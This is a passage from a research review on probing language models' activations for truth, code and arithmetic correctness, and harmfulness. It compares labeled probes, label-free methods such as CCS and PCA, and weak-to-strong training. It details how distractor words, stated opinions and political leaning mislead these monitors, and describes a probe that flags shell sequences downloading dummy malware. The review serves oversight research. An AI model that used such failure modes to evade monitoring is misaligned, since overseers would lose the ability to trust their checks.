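$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe still works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones.

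Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all of this in a single chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At every layer, they trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but up to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. In later layers $t_G$ dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements too. A near-perfect score in an early layer can therefore come from a direction that doesn't represent truth.

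Bao and colleagues ran the same test on eight Llama models, counting a topic as a success if a probe trained on affirmative statements scored above 0.5 on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in Llama-3.1-70B. The chat versions gave the same counts, except that the largest succeeded on all six. A representation of truth that is consistent across negation therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training.

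They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. This is plausible, but they probed the smaller models at layers 12 and 13. In the model that Poulis and colleagues tested, the two directions were still equally strong at layer 12, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers later. An AUROC just above 0.5 is also a very low bar for success.

### From simple statements to questions and lies

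The most encouraging results for base models come from training probes on simple statements and testing them on harder material. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B, and these also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or", though less well on "or" for several topics. The probes also transferred to trivia questions and to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On MMLU they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so labels on easy material were at least as useful as labels on the hard material. This is close to what the alignment hope requires, although the labels were all correct.

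The practical benefit was modest. Bao and colleagues had the base model answer each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. So the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. The results in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) are less encouraging. It reports that truth representations degrade under superficial changes to how a statement is presented, in several model families and with several kinds of probe.

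Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes transfer between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. In the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels counted true statements as lies. It is debatable whether a truth probe should pass the second test, because the test's labels follow the user's expectations instead of the facts.

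Ying and colleagues also compared base and chat models, and here truth probes generalized less well to the first kind of lying after post-training. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

### Arithmetic and reasoning steps

Many probes for skills classify the model's own answers rather than statements written by someone else. When a model makes a mistake, it may well represent its wrong answer as true. A probe that detects the mistake must then rely on something else, such as the model's uncertainty.

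In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the chat model Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and recorded the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. They looked for the first digit of the answer. A probe that tried to read the digit as a position along one straight line failed. Digits were instead arranged around a circle, so a probe with two weight vectors could find the digit from an angle:

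$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h).$$

This probe recovered the digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time. A second probe of the same type recovered the *correct* digit more than 90% of the time, on a dataset where the model got half the answers wrong. To check that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues showed that the numbers to be added were readable as early as layer 5, but the sum became readable only in much deeper layers.

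Comparing the two digits can detect errors, since a disagreement predicts a mistake in the model's answer. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate when applied without retraining to steps in school word problems. So the model contained good information about the correct sum even when it wrote the wrong one. But the best method for reading that information didn't use a single direction for "correct", which makes arithmetic hard to compare with truth on the usual linear tests.

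In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell which intermediate answers were correct in longer solutions by reasoning models. These models write out many steps and often reach several answers before settling on one. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a base model. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic questions.

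| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer well within mathematics but not reliably between mathematics and logic. The losses are smaller than this suggests. The logic probe scores higher on all three mathematics datasets than on logic itself, so KnowLogic must be a hard test for any probe. A transfer score should be compared with what a probe trained on the target dataset achieves, and by that standard the logic probe loses 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH. (On AIME it slightly beats the probe trained on AIME, which scored 0.80, but the test set had only 30 problems.)

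The same kind of probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Training on long reasoning may therefore strengthen the signal, although the two models were also judging different solutions. Some evidence suggests the signal is present before that training. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads stopped it from verifying its own answers. They found similar components in the base model.

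### Code

Working code is harder for probes to recognize than a true sentence about a city, and the results depend heavily on the test. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) computed the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect programs in four chat models. It then used that difference as a direction to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25%.

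The best method was right 71% to 77% of the time when fitted and tested on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries. For Mistral, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the direction was fitted on MBPP+, another set of programming problems. Directions fitted on MBPP+ transferred much better to HumanEval, a set of short self-contained functions. For Qwen, the MBPP+ direction was slightly more accurate on HumanEval (79.1%) than one fitted on HumanEval by the same method (74.5%).

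A difference in style may explain part of the high scores. Ribeiro and colleagues paired the benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt, so the direction could partly reflect who wrote the code. They also built pairs in which a small edit breaks a correct program, which removes most other differences. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind accurately but did not help to pick the correct program out of four. We would expect this if the original direction relied on style, but artificial bugs may also just differ from the ones models make.

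Probes can also predict success before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed the chat model Qwen3-4B at the end of each of 444 programming problems. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after he removed the linear effect of the problem's length. Length alone gave 0.657. Since there was no program to judge yet, the probe presumably detected how hard the problem was for the model, which isn't a representation of correct code.

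Errors may be easier to detect than correctness. According to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Tahimic and Cheng (2025) found directions that predict errors in code but none that predict correctness. None of these probes measures security, and code that passes its tests can still be unsafe.

### Factual recall

Factual recall is the skill closest to truth, since every truth probe on simple facts depends on it. One way to probe for it is to predict whether the model's answer to a factual question is correct, as Azizian and colleagues did in three chat models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on one set of general knowledge questions worked on other such sets, but not on biology questions or arithmetic.

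The other way is to probe for the fact itself. Garg reanalysed work by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who trained probes on base Llama-2 models to predict a place's coordinates from the activation at the end of its name. For places around the world, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model explained 91% of the variation in location. The spelling of the names alone explained 61%, so the probe captured about 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For places in New York City, the probe explained 36% and spelling 33%, so there is almost no evidence that the model represents where they are. Factual knowledge, like truth, therefore stands out in a base model only in some cases.

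### How truth depends on skill

A model must compare 51 with 67 before it can represent the statement "51 is larger than 67" as false. A probe that classifies such statements correctly could be detecting either their truth or the result of the comparison, because the two always agree.

Garg's text classifier can compare two numbers without a language model. It can give the first number a weight that rises with its size and the second a weight that falls with its size, so that adding the weights amounts to subtracting one number from the other. It probably learned to do this from the labels alone.

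Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses every label but keeps the numbers the same, which separates a statement's truth from which number is larger. The text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe on the base model Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, so it had mostly learned which number was larger. The 70B model's probe was right 55% of the time, close to guessing. Training on both kinds of statement removes this shortcut, and the resulting probes transfer to statements about Spanish vocabulary.

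The dependence also limits how well a truth probe can do. Suppose a model works out the correct result for a share $q$ of sums, and its wrong results almost never match the answer given in the statement. It then accepts a share $q$ of the true equations and rejects nearly all of the false ones. A probe that reads this verdict without error has

$$\text{AUROC} = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

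Poulis and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 for equations with three operations when the prompt asked the chat model whether they were correct. In this simple picture, a model that solved 18% of the equations would get that score even if truth were its most salient concept. They did not check how many of the equations the models could solve, so we can't tell from the low score whether truth wasn't salient or the model couldn't do the arithmetic.

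The factual tasks suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject. Statements about one or two cities became separable in the early to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and arithmetic much later. But statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, also became separable late, with an AUROC of 0.82. These require the same kind of knowledge as the easy statements, plus counting.

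### One truth direction or many signals of correctness

If a model has one general truth direction, a probe trained on one task should work on any other task the model can do. If it has only task-specific signals, the probe should do well on its own task and poorly on others, even where a probe trained on those tasks would succeed.

Some results clearly favour a shared truth direction. In the chat model that Poulis and colleagues studied, a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on average on simple factual statements, and 1.00 when the prompt asked the model to evaluate the statement. Adding numbers and locating cities have little in common except that the result can be true or false. Other results are evidence against a shared direction. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

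Azizian and colleagues make the strongest case that each task has its own correctness signal. Their probes for different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, and a probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh. When they plotted the activations, the points grouped more by task than by whether the answer was correct. This is a problem for methods that learn without labels, because the type of task would be more salient than correctness.

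However, a low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different things. Ying and colleagues point out that activations vary along relatively few dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining ones without disagreeing about any example. They propose weighting the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

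This measure predicted transfer between datasets almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). That is partly to be expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another that closely agrees with it must also do well.

Ying and colleagues argue that both views are partly right. A probe trained on all their domains together worked on all of them, including both kinds of lying, so a general direction exists even though probes trained on one domain often miss it. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked in only one domain. Steering along these specific directions worked better than steering along the general one, which made the model's answers slightly worse.

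This doesn't fully explain the failure that Azizian and colleagues found when training on six tasks, but the two studies labelled different things. Most of Ying and colleagues' data consisted of statements whose truth the model could recognize. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers. If a model answers wrongly because it has learned something false, even a perfect truth direction would mark that answer as true. Their results are therefore good evidence against a universal detector of mistakes, but weaker evidence against a general representation of truth.

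Ying and colleagues needed correct labels from every domain to find a direction that also covered lying. A learner trained only on labels for easy cases may find a narrower direction, as Schwarz's probes did when trained on broad labels for harm.

### What can be compared

The table lists the main results. Scores are AUROCs unless marked as accuracies. The "reasoning" model is a base model further trained on long solutions.

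| Study | Model | Task | Labels for training | In-domain score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Facts about animals | | 1.00 | Above 0.5 on negated statements for 4 of 6 topics |
| Marks and Tegmark, in Garg | Llama-2-70B (base) | Cities, affirmative and negated | | | 99% accuracy on negated Spanish vocabulary |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | Five kinds of truth | About 960 for most kinds | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 on lies |
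| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | Counting over five cities | 1,400 | 0.82 | 0.57 from two cities to five |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (chat) | Errors in the model's own sums | 560 | Over 90% accuracy | About 85% accuracy on word problems |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (reasoning) | Intermediate answers in MATH | About 5,000, from 1,000 problems | 0.84 | 0.83 on GSM8K, 0.63 on logic |
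| Ribeiro and colleagues | Mistral-7B (chat) | Picking one program of four | Up to 114 pairs | 73.5% accuracy | 36.3% accuracy from MBPP+ |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B (chat) | Whether future code will pass | 355 | 0.88 | |

The results use different metrics, but we can roughly convert them to AUROC by assuming, as before, that probe scores are normally distributed. An accuracy of 90% on balanced data corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. Picking the correct program out of four 73.5% of the time corresponds to about 0.87, and doing so 36.3% of the time corresponds to about 0.61. On this common scale, the best skill probes are not far behind the truth probes.

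Comparisons within a row are reasonably safe after allowing for the difficulty of the new test set, because the model and the type of probe stay the same. Comparisons between rows are unreliable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much the wording reveals the label, and because some labels describe a statement while others describe the model's own performance. Both rows for base models are about truth, so the table has no skill probe on a base model to compare them with.

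Poulis and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they tested facts and arithmetic in the same chat models with the same kind of probe. The comparison is still not fully fair, since the probes had 1,116 labels for simple facts and 700 for arithmetic, and the harder statements were longer. These label counts also don't show which concept needs fewer labels. Testing that would require an experiment like Tyagi and Heimersheim's on both kinds of statement.

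## Which concept is found when no labels are given

The probes compared so far learned from correct labels, which fixed the concept in advance. A more direct test of relative salience is to apply a method that needs no labels to texts that differ in several ways, and check which difference it finds. In base models, such methods find toxicity easily. They also find truth when little else stands out, but when the texts also differ in stated opinion or political leaning, they often find that instead.

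### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known label-free probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS needs only a list of yes-or-no questions. The researcher attaches both answers to each question to make a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and another text $x^-$ ending in "No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't have to know which.

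The two activations also differ simply because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then fitted a linear probe that converts an activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

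The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is zero only when one of them is 0, which rules out the trivial solution of giving every text a probability of 0.5.

This loss doesn't depend on which answer is right, so CCS splits the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever assignment of true and false gave the better result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a less obvious way for labels to enter such methods, since anyone who writes a matched pair of true and false sentences has to know which is correct. CCS avoids this by attaching both answers to every question.

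Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting the two activations in each pair and applying principal component analysis (PCA). In the toy example, PCA found whichever concept varied most. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, accuracy was 70.1% for PCA, 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for asking the models directly, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth tends to be salient in language models.

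This conclusion is narrow because truth only has to stand out among the things that distinguish a "Yes" from a "No". Subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share, such as their topic. The question also helps by naming the concept, unlike the prompt in the poem experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the label-free method failed.

Most of the models were also not base models in the sense used here. The exception is GPT-J, whose only training was to predict the next token. On GPT-J, CCS was 61.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 78.1% for a probe trained with labels, so it closed about 42% of the gap between the two. On UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, it closed about 81%. GPT-J may simply be a weaker model, but these results support the salience of truth in base models less than the overall average does.

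### Why the loss fits other concepts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now take a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

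which is the best possible value. A probe that detects animals thus satisfies the loss as well as one that detects truth.

The proof shows that such probes would be optimal, not that training will find them. A linear probe can only use properties that the activations encode along some direction, and several properties may qualify. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why training tends to favour the most prominent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so

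$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which allows a confident probe. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. So a direction along which the pairs differ a lot also tends to have a low CCS loss. This would explain why CCS and PCA perform so similarly. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual examples more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would.

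### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues were the first to show in experiments that a different concept can displace the intended one. They mainly used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. CCS and PCA did well on the ordinary prompts. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA now separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model represented the right answer but the label-free methods didn't find it.

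One might expect the random word to cancel out, since it is the same in both texts of a pair. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because the model also represents combinations of features. Changing "negative" to "positive" may have a slightly different effect before "Banana" than before "Shed". In simplified form, the difference between the two activations of pair $i$ is then

$$\delta_i = s + w_i\, d + y_i\, t,$$

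where $s$ is the average effect of changing the answer, $w_i$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and $y_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Subtracting the averages removes $s$ but leaves the other two terms. If $d$ and $t$ are perpendicular and $d$ is longer, PCA finds the random word.

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice and added that everyone agrees with her. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that a probe could get this result without finding a representation of her beliefs, by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. An instruction-tuned model showed a similar pattern, but it was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

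Laurito and colleagues repeated these tests on smaller models, most of them base models. On Mistral-7B, random words reduced CCS to 53% accuracy and PCA to 51%, while a labeled probe reached 94%. Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than in the original experiment. It reduced CCS accuracy to 56%, but few of the probes predicted her opinion.

A third result, found with Chinchilla, did not replicate with Mistral. The prompt contained examples in which Alice gave the wrong answer whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers with Chinchilla, but none did with Mistral, where PCA was 100% accurate on texts about companies. Yet the same examples lowered the accuracy of Mistral's own answers on these texts from 96% to 39%. Alice's habit therefore strongly affected what Mistral wrote, even though it was not prominent in the activations that the researchers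 examined.

Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference. If they are right, larger models may represent other people's beliefs more prominently, and truth could become harder to find without labels as models improve. This would conflict with Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that larger models usually need fewer labels. However, the two experiments also differ in model family and other details, so the explanation is uncertain.

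The wording of the prompt affects how easily truth is found without labels, even when the prompt contains no distracting opinion. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included common misconceptions. A labeled probe was 81% accurate under each of three prompts. PCA, which uses no labels, was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt asked for careful, literal answers. A concept's salience therefore depends partly on the prompt, even when a labeled probe detects the concept equally well.

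### Competing concepts in one base model

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data, using Llama 3.1 base models. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried methods that only prompt the model and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. One of these, a bootstrapping method, reuses the model's own labels as examples. They also tried *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains a probe with correct labels on a much easier task, in this case statements that one number is larger than another.

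In the first test, the task was to choose the better of two solutions to a school maths problem from GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect. One of the two, chosen at random, also had an extra feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution's answer. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different verb tense. Two further tests used texts that already vary in two ways. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness, among other things. The table gives the results for the model with 8 billion parameters.

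| Texts | Concept requested in the prompt | Competing concept | Result for most methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Correctness | A professor's agreement | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Maths solutions | Correctness | Punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| Maths solutions | Correctness | Verb tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |
| LIAR | Political leaning | Factual correctness | Found political leaning |
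| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Found political leaning |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Sexual explicitness | Found toxicity |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | Matched toxicity at least about as well |

Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods find whichever concept is most salient. The last four rows are especially informative because they use the same texts and methods with different prompts. The results mostly didn't change with the prompt, although they should have if each concept were salient enough when requested.

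Position probably explains why "Banana" and "Shed" had a large effect while punctuation had a small one. Farquhar and colleagues put the random word at the very end of the text, where the probes read the activation, whereas the extra punctuation was inside one of the solutions. Chang and colleagues' results on harmfulness directions also suggest that activations at the last token strongly reflect that token, so a word placed there can displace the intended concept.

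### Truth and political leaning

The LIAR result has two possible explanations. The model may have represented factual correctness while the methods picked up political leaning, or the model's own judgment of what is correct may have followed political leaning. Prompting methods also failed, which fits the second explanation because they rely on the model's answers and not on a search through its activations.

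Another test supports this explanation. Canavan and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on maths solutions mixed with opinions on political questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. In a forum post on the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that the bootstrapping method ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. If the model's concept of truth is itself biased, a better search for that concept would not fix this problem.

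Task difficulty probably contributed too. To check a politician's claim about spending, a model needs a particular figure, but the choice of topic and words often reveals the speaker's political leaning. Factual correctness might do better against political leaning on claims that an 8-billion-parameter model can easily check.

The mixture of maths and opinions was also a test of whether the methods could recognize questions without a definite answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

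$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the truth scores for maths and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The value is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 1 if nearly all the variation is within the maths scores. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, even though some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

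CCS failed differently. It separated the maths from the politics, apparently because the type of text was more salient than whether an answer was correct. Azizian and colleagues saw the same kind of grouping by task in chat models. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme mixture of maths and politics is unlikely in practice, but a real dataset could contain a less obvious division of the same kind.

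### Toxicity and other kinds of harm

Toxicity is the safety concept that stands out most clearly in these tests, partly because many toxic comments contain abusive words. This is useful for detecting toxicity but can make other kinds of harm harder to detect. A label-free detector meant for sexual content may end up detecting insults instead, and its output could still look reasonable because a moderator would want to remove both.

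Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". They tested base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2, along with a version of Llama trained to detect unsafe content. Accuracy reached 75% in only 28% of the models' layers. The chat versions did better than the base versions, so post-training may make the distinction easier to find without labels.

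These results don't show whether CCS found harm or truth. Most of the harmful statements are also false, or at least statements most writers would reject, so a truth probe would sort them in much the same way. To separate the two, the dataset would also need true but harmful statements, such as accurate instructions for making a poison, and harmless false statements.

None of these experiments puts a safety concept in direct competition with a skill, so they can't establish that harmfulness is more salient than coding ability. In Civil Comments, both concepts concern safety. In the maths problems, correctness depends on a skill, but it competed only with an opinion and features of style. A more direct test would use programs that vary independently in whether they work and whether they are malicious. Researchers could ask about each property in turn, as Canavan and colleagues did with LIAR,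 and see whether the concept found by the label-free methods changes with the prompt.

### Rare malicious commands

The test closest to a practical safety problem used sequences of ten shell commands that GPT-4o mini had written while doing system administration tasks. In the safe sequences it tried to do the task honestly, and in the malicious ones it also tried to download and run a dummy malware file. Canavan and colleagues asked the base models whether each sequence was suspicious.

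In practice, most commands are harmless, and someone without labels can't balance the training set. This is a problem for CCS and PCA because they subtract the average of the "Yes" answers and the average of the "No" answers separately. If every training sequence is safe, "Yes, this is suspicious" is always false and "No" is always true. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the answer word, but it then also removes the average difference between true and false answers, which the probe is supposed to find.

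Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Performance was low even with balanced data. For example, CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on the 8-billion-parameter model. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that used the training data exceeded 0.75 on either model, and several did worse than with balanced data.

Imbalance was less harmful in the maths problems. CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when the training set contained only incorrect solutions, but much worse when it contained only correct ones. Subtracting the average should hurt performance in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. Incorrect solutions may differ more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the subtraction.

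In the forum post, Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced shell commands partly to salient features such as length, although their paper says that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. The label-free method may instead have picked up differences in style, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. The prompts also used Llama's chat format, which may be unfamiliar to a base model.

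### From comparing numbers to detecting malware

The easy-to-hard probe achieved the best result on the shell commands. It was trained only on labeled statements that one number is larger than another, yet it ranked malicious sequences above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67. The share of safe commands had no effect on the probe because it was not trained on any commands.

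This is one of the most encouraging results for the alignment hope, because it suggests that the larger base model represents the correctness of an answer similarly for trivial sums and for questions about malware. If so, a developer could label only questions that anyone can check, train a probe on them, and use it on harder ones. The probe only had to detect whether "Yes" or "No" was the correct answer. It did not have to learn a concept of harm, because the prompt described the suspicious behaviour to look for.

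A similar dataset misled Marks and Tegmark's probe, which mostly learned which number was larger. The contrast pairs probably helped here, because the same two numbers appear in the "True" and "False" versions of each statement. Information about which is larger therefore largely cancels out in the difference, leaving whether the attached answer is right. The difference in style between the safe and malicious sequences is also less of a concern, since the probe could not have learned it.

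However, the same type of probe failed on LIAR and Civil Comments, where it followed political leaning and toxicity much as the label-free methods did. Correct labels on an easy task are not enough when the model's answer to the harder question depends on the wrong concept. Labels on number comparisons contain no information about politics, so a probe trained on them can't learn to ignore it.

### Attempts to find the right concept

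If the most salient concept is the wrong one, the intended concept may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components. In one version, each probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the rest on most examples and a negative weight otherwise. Another version gave more weight to probes that did better on number comparisons. They also trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the labeled number comparisons.

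Only combinations of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR. They failed on Civil Comments, where only bootstrapped prompting followed sexual explicitness more than toxicity. No method worked reliably across all the tests.

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before the search. Their method, Cluster-Norm, groups pairs by the average of their two activations and subtracts the averages within each group. In the equation for random words, every pair in the "Banana" group has the same $s + d$, so this subtraction removes both terms and leaves only the part related to the correct answer. On Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to maths problems with a professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve the results, perhaps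 because the opinion did not divide the activations into groups as clearly as the random words did.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong generalization, or consider models that deliberately interfere with the search. They also warn that failures could go unnoticed. In all of these experiments, the researchers had correct labels to check what a method had found. Someone using a label-free method to look for violations that people can't recognize wouldn't have those labels, and a probe for the wrong concept could look as confident and consistent as a probe for the right one.

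## What weak, random and self-generated labels elicit

Label-free probes search a model's activations for a concept without changing the model. Researchers can also train or prompt the whole base model with poor labels, either random or generated by a smaller model or the base model itself, and compare the result with training on correct labels. This comes closer to the alignment hope than any probe does. Base models often do almost as well with poor labels as with a few thousand correct ones, but this is as true of school maths as of truthfulness. Few experiments measure harmlessness on its own, and most of those use small models.

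### Weak labels from a smaller model

In a study of weak-to-strong generalization by Burns and colleagues (2023), each weak supervisor was a small base model fine-tuned on correct labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then labelled the other half for a larger base model, the student. The models' pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

They did this for three kinds of task: 22 language datasets covering subjects such as sentiment, science and ethics; chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move; and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. Developers use reward models to score a chat model's replies during training, so this task is the closest of the three to alignment in practice.

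| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

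Reward modelling usually recovered the least, although chess did worse with the smallest supervisors. This is evidence against the idea that concepts related to alignment are easier to elicit than skills. But people prefer one reply to another for many reasons, including accuracy, clarity and style, so the task doesn't isolate harmlessness or honesty. Burns and colleagues said they couldn't explain why reward modelling differed from the language datasets.

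The language datasets could have given a better comparison. Four of them come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments such as whether an excuse is valid, and another tests knowledge of science. But the plots identify the datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether models recovered more of the gap on moral judgments than on science questions.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, the researchers countered this with a loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgment:

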